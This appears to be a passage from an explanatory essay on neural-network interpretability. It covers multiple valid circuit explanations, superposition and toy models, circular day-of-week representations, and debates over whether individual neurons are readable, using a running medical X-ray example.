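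Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument comes from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to networks. A network's success would be equally miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and those activations pass the tests for being representations, its success would be a strange coincidence unless it described the network's real mechanism.

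I would take the argument to support less than a doctor needs.

The tumour network's success at the first hospital is no miracle either, because something inside the network corresponds to a real thing in the world, the scanner mark. Success shows that a network has found a regularity, but a doctor may not accept that regularity as a reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

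One can also doubt whether activations represent anything. A feature may be active whenever a lung opacity is present without representing it, just as smoke accompanies fire without representing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, and removing that information must make the network worse at its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if researchers patch the opacity feature into the network's run on a healthy lung, the network should become more likely to treat the lung as cloudy.

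These criteria do not fully determine what a feature represents. If the opacity feature also responds to shirt buttons, the network may be mistaking buttons for opacities, or the feature may represent "opacity or button". Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem. It matters little for a patient with a button on her X-ray, because under either interpretation the active feature is not a sound reason for the diagnosis.

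A network might also rely on concepts that no human can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts and conjecture that they matter little or not at all to a network's behaviour, but give no argument for this. If the conjecture is wrong, some predictions may be impossible to justify to people, because a radiologist cannot judge a reason she does not understand.

Hornischer and Leitgeb treat neurons themselves as reasons and measure how strongly each one favours a given claim. They record a neuron's activations on a sample of inputs, such as 1,024 pictures of digits. To find out how strongly it favours "this is a 3", they weight each picture by *e* raised to the power of the neuron's activation and calculate how much this changes the odds of a 3:

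strength = ½ × log(new odds / old odds)

Suppose the sample has two 3s, each with an activation of 2, and two other digits, each with an activation of 0. The odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the strength is 1. One neuron in LeNet favoured "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36. The method also works for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, because a neuron can favour several claims to different degrees.

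However, this measures association within the sample. In pictures from the first hospital, a neuron that detects the scanner mark would be a strong reason for "tumour". Hornischer and Leitgeb separately test whether a network's reasons match the structure of the data, but data from the same hospital would contain the same misleading pattern.

The philosopher John Zerilli argued in 2022 that explanations are broadly right to give up some completeness, and even some realism about the computation, so that people can understand them. The X-ray example partly supports him. Leaving out the clear margin would simplify the explanation harmlessly, because the network would report the disease with or without it, but leaving out the scanner mark would hide what the doctor has to know. An incomplete explanation is good enough if the missing parts could not change her judgement, but someone usually has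 to examine those parts to find out.

### Several explanations for one network

Two incompatible explanations of the same network could both pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same answers but take different intermediate steps.

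The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed its circuits, the parts that might compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit, meaning logical steps that fitted the activations of its neurons. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out the steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. So even intervening on the intermediate steps could not establish which algorithm the network used.

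The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

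All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might be different. Evidence from language models is mixed. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, all for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits' connections varied with how common the tokens were, and even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different results. Yet the circuits worked almost equally well for all tokens, and their internal activations were interchangeable. They seemed to be different descriptions of one mechanism, which is a much milder problem than two incompatible algorithms.

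Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of each of his 12-neuron groups. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its answer, though he chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. A researcher who had found only one of these subsets might easily have presented it as the cause of the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns against concluding that a circuit is the only one because it works.

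One reply is that explanations do not have to be unique to be useful. When Makelov and colleagues criticised a patching method because it activated dormant pathways, its defenders answered that its explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the network. That defence is fair if the goal is control, but it does not help a doctor who wants to know why the network reached a particular diagnosis when no one had intervened on it.

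Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. This rules out some candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained in their experiments. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely because it involves one more neuron.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has only one ideal explanation. They count an explanation as faithful only if it matches the activations in every layer, which is stricter than matching the output. But the rival interpretations of the XOR circuits also matched the activations of the neurons they covered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same research unit as the XOR experiments, argues that even people who believe in a single true algorithm need evidence that can distinguish it from the alternatives. It recommends more varied and better targeted interventions, because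 an interpretation that passes one kind of test may fail another.

Two teams might trace the X-ray diagnosis through different sets of neurons. If both ended at the scanner mark, the difference would not matter, and the doctor should disregard the prediction. If one team ended at the mark and the other at the lung opacity, both might be right, because the network could have two routes to the same answer. Researchers could then cover the mark and run the network again. If it still predicted the disease, the opacity would have been enough without the mark, and the doctor would have a better reason to take the prediction seriously.

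## Why are dense representations so hard to read?

The X-ray example listed three features with their names and activations. A real network has no such list, so someone has to work out which combinations of its activations mean anything. This is hard partly because dense representations fit a lot of information into few numbers, which is also what makes them useful.

### Many cases in few units

A network with ten on-off units can tell ten things apart if it reserves one unit for each, or up to 2^10 (1,024) if it uses the units in combination. Each additional unit doubles that maximum, so *n* units used in combination can distinguish up to 2^n things.

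Researchers call such a code distributed. If the network uses all 1,024 combinations, any one unit is on in 512 of them, and those 512 may have nothing else in common. Someone who learns that the fourth unit is on can rule out half the possibilities, but they need to know the state of all ten units to tell what the network has recognised.

A distributed code can still be readable if each unit stands for a property. For example, three units for "large", "striped" and "tame" could distinguish eight kinds of animal. According to Barez and colleagues, the neurons in Hinton's 1986 network encoded interpretable features of the concepts it had learned. Such a code also helps with new cases, because whatever the network learns about striped animals applies to new striped animals. But training rewards correct outputs, and a network can produce those whether or not each unit represents a single property.

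Even readable neurons often work in groups. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to overlapping ranges of angles, so the pattern across several detectors shows the angle more precisely than any one of them does. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that neurons rarely fire alone, and warns that studying the picture that activates each neuron most can be misleading.

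### Axes that nobody chose

The numbers in an activation are coordinates, and coordinates depend on the axes. Take a point at (3, 1) and measure it along two new axes, turned by 45 degrees. One points halfway between the old axes, and the other is perpendicular to it:

first number: (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83

second number: (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41

The same point now has the coordinates (2.83, 1.41). Suppose the next layer computes a score with the weights 2 and 1. With the original coordinates, the score is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. If we rotate the weights in the same way, they become about 2.12 and 0.71, and the score is still 2.12×2.83 + 0.71×1.41 = 7. The two versions of the network give the same output for every input. But if the first coordinate represented "fur" in one version, no single coordinate would represent it in the other, and nothing in the network's behaviour shows which version has the right axes.

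The residual stream of a transformer has this problem, and so do word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) concludes that studying the individual numbers in a word embedding makes no sense. Researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

A non-linear function that acts on each number separately makes the axes matter again. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). On the new axes, the same point is (1.41, 2.83). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and turning the axes back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). So we can no longer turn the axes without changing what the network computes.

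This makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with neurons, because a neuron that responds to just one feature can pass it on or block it independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues consider special axes only the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

Researchers can use statistics to look for better axes when the existing ones are arbitrary. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to a small language network and followed its hidden states word by word through a sentence. But the directions of greatest variation need not be the meaningful ones. Dey and colleagues built 28 artificial edge detectors whose responses depended on the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. Principal component analysis missed the angle, perhaps because its directions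 must be perpendicular. A related method, which finds statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. The researchers could tell which method had succeeded only because they had built the detectors.

### Features as directions

Most attempts to find features rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features as directions in the space of its activations. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and has the direction W₁, and so on, the activation vector is

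x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The dense code for fur, wheels and water had this form. The hypothesis allows the relationship between the input and the features to be complex. A network may need many layers to recognise fur, but once it has, it adds a multiple of the fur direction.

Elhage and colleagues argue that storing features as directions is useful because the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas retrieving a feature stored in some other way would take more than one layer. The best-known evidence that networks store features as directions comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

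The evidence is more mixed than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the popular GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

The result can also depend on how researchers define the feature. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Researchers tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum. Probes that had to distinguish white pieces from black ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which might have suggested that the network did not represent the board linearly. But accuracy rose to 99% in one of the middle layers when the probes had to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. So a failed search for a direction may only mean that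 the researchers defined the feature differently from the way the network represents it.

### More directions than dimensions

In a space with *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. A layer with 10,000 numbers could therefore hold at most 10,000 features without overlap. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fits can grow exponentially with *d*.

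The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. In 10,000 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is typically only about 0.01, positive or negative. By a standard estimate, such a space can hold at least 70 billion directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.1, which puts every pair within six degrees of a right angle. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this estimate.

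According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this room. This causes interference, because each active feature makes others look slightly active too. If 100 features are active at once in our 10,000 dimensions, the random overlaps typically add up to about 0.1 for an absent feature, which is easy to distinguish from a feature present at strength 1. If 10,000 are active at once, the interference is typically about 1, and measuring along a feature's direction alone can't show whether that feature is present.

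Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse. Similarly, in compressed sensing, one generally can't recover a long list of numbers from a shorter summary, but often can if most of the numbers are zero. Elhage and colleagues think many real features are sparse enough, since most places in a picture don't contain a dog's head and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

### A network with invented features

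To find out whether a network would learn superposition by itself, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input *x* was a list of *n* numbers, which they treated as the features. A feature was zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a shorter one, *h*, and then reconstruct the original:

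h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying *h* by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far *h* lies along each of these directions. The network then adds the biases *b*, one constant per feature. A negative bias lowers the result a little, so ReLU can turn small amounts of interference into zero.

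Training minimised the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The squared error counts for more if the feature is important, just as a classifier of dog breeds loses more by ignoring floppy ears than by ignoring some minor detail.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile for such a network.

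The opposite pairs are easiest to understand with two features and a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. This works perfectly until both are present. If both equal 1, *h* is 0 and they vanish. Alternatively, the network could use the number for the first feature only and always guess the average for the second. If the features are equally important and occur independently, the average total squared errors are:

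| How often each feature is present | Drop one feature | Store both |
|---|---|---|
| always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both is better when each feature is present in fewer than about 57% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues calculated the best arrangement for a range of sparsities and importances and compared it with the arrangements trained networks learned. In both the theory and the experiment, one arrangement gave way abruptly to the other.

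### Five features in two numbers

The pentagon shows more clearly why the code is hard to read. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and each is 72 degrees from its neighbours. Neighbouring features then overlap by cos 72°, which is 0.309, and non-neighbouring features by cos 144°, which is −0.809. We set every bias to −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the network computes:

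| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along its direction | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After the bias | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers feature 1 at 0.691, somewhat too weak, and correctly reports the others as absent. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the result is quite different:

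| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along its direction | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After the bias | −0.118 | 0.309 | −0.118 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the features that are present have vanished, and feature 2, which is absent, appears at 0.309.

Features 1 and 3 together produce the hidden numbers (0.19, 0.59), and feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 produces exactly the same pair. No method of reading those two numbers can determine which features were in the input, even with a complete and correct list of the five directions. A later layer that receives only the two numbers can't distinguish the cases either. An interpreter who reports that the network has detected feature 2 may therefore describe the network accurately even though the picture contained features 1 and 3 instead.

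The network recovers some pairs of features perfectly. Features 1 and 2, for example, are neighbours, so each adds 0.309 to the other, which cancels the bias. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours. When only one feature is present, the bias wipes it out if it is weaker than 0.309.

How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is independently present in 1% of inputs, only about one input in 1,000 contains two or more. That share rises to 81% when each feature is present in half of all inputs, which makes the code nearly useless.

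The two hidden units are also hard to read one at a time. If we draw feature 1 along the first axis, the first unit responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5 and negatively to features 3 and 4. If these features were unrelated, the unit would be polysemantic. Superposition is thus one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, though researchers disagree about how many it explains in real networks.

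Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks approximate much larger and sparser ones in which every feature has its own neuron. But they write that it is very unclear what one can generalise from their experiments. They knew the features in those experiments because they had invented them, but nobody has a list of the features a language model represents.

### Days of the week in a circle

Each feature described so far has been a single number along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports exceptions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two small language models, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do those for the months.

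A circle suits the days better than a line, which would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. If Monday is day 0, an ideal circle places day *k* at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Both coordinates are needed to keep the days in order. The first alone does not identify the day, since Tuesday and Sunday, for instance, share the value 0.62. The second is different for every day, but it puts Monday, at 0, between Thursday and Friday.

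Engels and colleagues had to show that the circle is not really two ordinary features. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. A circle does not split this way because its two coordinates constrain each other. Real activations met the definition only approximately, so the researchers measured how close each feature came to being reducible. Of 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, those for days, months and years were among the 28 least reducible.

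They then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral correctly answered 31 and 125. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

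The circles are compatible with some versions of the linear representation hypothesis, because a circle lies in a flat plane and two weighted sums are enough to find a point on it. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this sense. They reject only the claim that every feature needs just one direction, and propose a revised superposition hypothesis in which features occupy small, nearly perpendicular subspaces. Lee and colleagues list other reported shapes, including spirals for numbers and, in a type of recurrent network, concentric layers for a token's position in a sequence.

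### Following the curve

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published several studies of such shapes. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which introduces the studies, argues that curved structures, or manifolds, are common in networks because they reflect the structure of the world. For example, January and February appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns the statistics of text tends to place them close together.

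Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such curves matter for what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities and compared distances between the same pairs of answers on both. These are the correlations:

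| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They also steered the model from one answer to another. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. An ideal circle helps explain this, because the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day.

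Curves are also hard to recognise from a list of single directions. Goodfire describes a curve on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". When a sparse autoencoder split this curve into directions, automatic labelling described them as things such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, and labels for the parties in legal opinions. Each description may be right about a small piece of the curve, but nobody would guess from the list that the pieces have to do with rhyme. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that sparse autoencoders can also capture a curve with one compact group of directions, which then have to be read together.

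### A ring or seven points?

A smooth curve suggests that positions between the days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) argued that the days behave more like seven separate points that happen to lie in a circle.

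They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day's position but changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes because they steered close to the output, where few layers remained to amplify or suppress the differences.

Gupta and colleagues next looked for anything that might lie between the days on the ring. Stating an exact hour shifted the activation along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally strong push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model evidently represents the time of day somewhere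 other than the ring.

Uncertainty did not fill the gaps either. When a sentence left open whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the activation usually moved towards the centre but stayed close to the line between the centre and one of the two days. In excerpts from real web pages, the surrounding text scattered the activations widely, but it shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

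They acknowledge that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently. Low sensitivity to steering also may not reliably identify the activations that occur naturally. Their result still shows why we can't assume that every point on a smooth curve has a meaning.

A circle also doesn't show how a network calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 as it would in ordinary arithmetic, gets 14, and converts this to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle of months. This is compatible with the earlier interventions on the circle, which showed that models read the starting day or month from it but didn't show that they do the addition there.

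### Could the strong feature hypothesis be wrong?

Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all features a network uses are linear directions, from the weak one, that some are. If a direction has to be one-dimensional, the circles contradict the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and neatly separated directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It still describes linear methods as worthwhile, because directions approximate many features well over a useful range.

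The weak version is hard to deny. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. But almost no result could disprove the weak version, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They want researchers to state which model, layer, feature and data a claim is about, so that an experiment could show it to be false. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for instance, researchers found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for those whose members occur together less often, such as companies and their chief executives.

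The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If so, a long enough list of features and their effects on each other would describe everything the network does. Such a description would appeal to anyone who wants to justify predictions, but there are several reasons to doubt the hypothesis.

There may be no natural list of a network's features. It is unclear whether "dog" is one feature or a combination of many breeds. A network that recognises three colours and three shapes could have six features, or nine if we count each combination, such as "red circle", as a feature. The longer list would not help us understand the network any better. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but this assumes that large networks would devote neurons to the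 same properties. They admitted that the definition was slightly circular and did not insist on it.

Some directions may also have a function in the network's computation but no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a network that repeats a calculation might count the repetitions. Someone who did not already understand the calculation could not work out the counter's purpose from any collection of texts that activate it.

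A more fundamental objection is that a system can act on knowledge it does not represent explicitly anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched through thousands of possible continuations. It stores a higher score for that move, but the score only records its decision. The reason is spread over the whole search, and no single feature represents it. Nobody knows how much of what a language model does works this way.

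Defenders can save the hypothesis by widening the definition of a feature to include planes, curves and concepts that no human has a word for, but this makes it much harder to refute and correspondingly less informative. If researchers fail to find a readable feature, they can't determine with current methods whether the network lacks the feature or has one that people cannot understand.

If the strong hypothesis is wrong, nobody could give a doctor a complete list of features as a reason to accept a diagnosis. She could still reject one because of a single feature, such as the scanner mark.

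## Are individual neurons really unreadable?

If one neuron detected the scanner mark and did nothing else, a doctor could check a single number to see whether a diagnosis might depend on the mark. By 2023, much of the field had given up on reading networks one neuron at a time. Nick Cammarata, whose own earlier work had helped discourage researchers from trying, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that they had given up too soon.

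### How neurons came to look unreadable

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces doubts about reading individual neurons to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Other researchers later noticed neurons that each fired for unrelated things. In 2020 Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

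Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that a neuron in InceptionV1, now a well-known example of a polysemantic neuron, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no feature that explained the response, and the neuron happened to respond to two unrelated features. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

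Neurons in language models looked even harder to read. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

In the same year, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata reports that the median neuron in Anthropic's study, which used a small one-layer model, scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

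Leavitt and Morcos raised a different doubt in 2020. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of picture, and these are the easiest to name. But Leavitt and Morcos pointed to experiments in which networks depended no more on these neurons than on others, and in which training a network to have fewer of them did little harm to its accuracy. So even a perfectly readable neuron may have little to do with a prediction.

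### A neuron for V shapes

Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors in 2020, now works at Goodfire. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata looks again at the familiar grid of cats and cars, spends a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common, and answers that it is a V shape.

A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the noses of bullet trains and the corners of pool tables also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

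"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it also accounts for the pool table. However, a broad enough label can unite almost any list. "Things one sees in a street" also covers cats and cars, although it wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire for lamp posts. Researchers could test the "V shape" label by showing the network plain drawings of Vs, and images of cats edited to have rounder faces. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, which is a more modest claim than saying it detects only Vs.

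If the label is right, the neuron is readable but gives only a weak reason for the answer "car", since a fox would activate it too. The network needs other neurons to tell a car from a fox. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit from 2020 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. He and Olah had thought that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit in which one does.

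This removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition but does not refute it. An MLP layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors they add to the stream cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Even if every neuron had only one meaning, the stream would have to hold those meanings in overlapping directions.

### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

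Under superposition, by contrast, a network can put two unrelated things on one neuron because they seldom occur together. We could then infer almost nothing about one from the other. If Cammarata is right, things that share a neuron usually have a connection that a person can discover, though it may take some work. In one large language model, he found a neuron that fired for "pr", for some web addresses encoded in Base64, and for some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

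Finding a connection between a neuron's meanings does not make its activation unambiguous. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is small, but several small steps can link very different meanings, and the activation alone doesn't show which one caused it. Cammarata suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This is a reasonable description of the neuron, but anyone explaining a particular prediction still has to find out which meaning applied.

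He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. In his most striking experiment, he retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He now considers 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. He found even the smallest versions broadly readable, though they should have been the least readable if networks started combining unrelated things when they ran short of neurons. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers came out messy again. He followed the least readable neurons he could find and saw that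 they had expanded to respond to related things rather than arbitrary new ones.

These results depend on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret. They also leave open whether the network has features that no single neuron represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original network and found additional curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Even for curve detectors, which are among the most readable neurons studied, a list of individual neurons would have missed some of the curves that the network can detect.

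### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Cammarata's figures for language models attracted the most attention. They come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job (often with small offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Each neuron in such models computes two weighted sums, applies SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to one of them, called the gate, and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate is 3 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate is −4, the activation is close to zero in both cases. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two poles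 separately. A neuron with two unrelated meanings, one at each pole, would count as two clean poles.

As thezvi rightly objects, the 1.7% and 90% figures, obtained three years apart, are not directly comparable. They were produced with different models and tools and, above all, to answer different questions, so they do not show that the share of readable neurons rose by that much.

| Result | Model | Question |
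|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Does a short explanation capture over half of the variation in the activation? |
| median of 0 out of 14 (2023) | a small one-layer model | How well can a person interpret the neuron? |
| about 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | Does the neuron have one main meaning? |
| about 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Does the pole have one main job? |

Whether a neuron seems readable depends on the question asked about it. Suppose that among 1,000 tokens, a neuron's activation is 10 on the three that mention Colorado and spread evenly between −1 and 1 on the other 997. "Fires for Colorado" describes its strong firings perfectly. But the many small activations together contribute slightly more variation than the three large ones, so the description captures only about 47% of the total. The neuron therefore fails the 2023 test, although an auditor in 2026 could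 record it as having one main job.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is the figure of about 70% that Cammarata got by re-examining GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, according to Hindustan Times. With a random sample of 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Since the model is the same as in 2023, most of the apparent progress must come from better tools and a less strict question, though we cannot tell how much each contributed.

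Cammarata warns against relying too much on any single score. The share of neurons with one job depends on what the auditor counts as "one thing" and how far they look into the weak activations. A neuron that fires most strongly for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and stories about other voyages. He considers these responses related, and in the sets he has examined more closely, he puts the share of strong activations without arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. An auditing tool had also labeled the *Titanic* neuron as having "unrelated jobs" because it checked only earlier words, although the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

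IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This disagreement is hard to resolve by discussing individual neurons, because a sympathetic reader can nearly always find some connection between the inputs that activate a neuron. A better approach would be to have several people label the same neurons independently and test whether their labels predict new activations.

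### Can descriptions predict strong firings?

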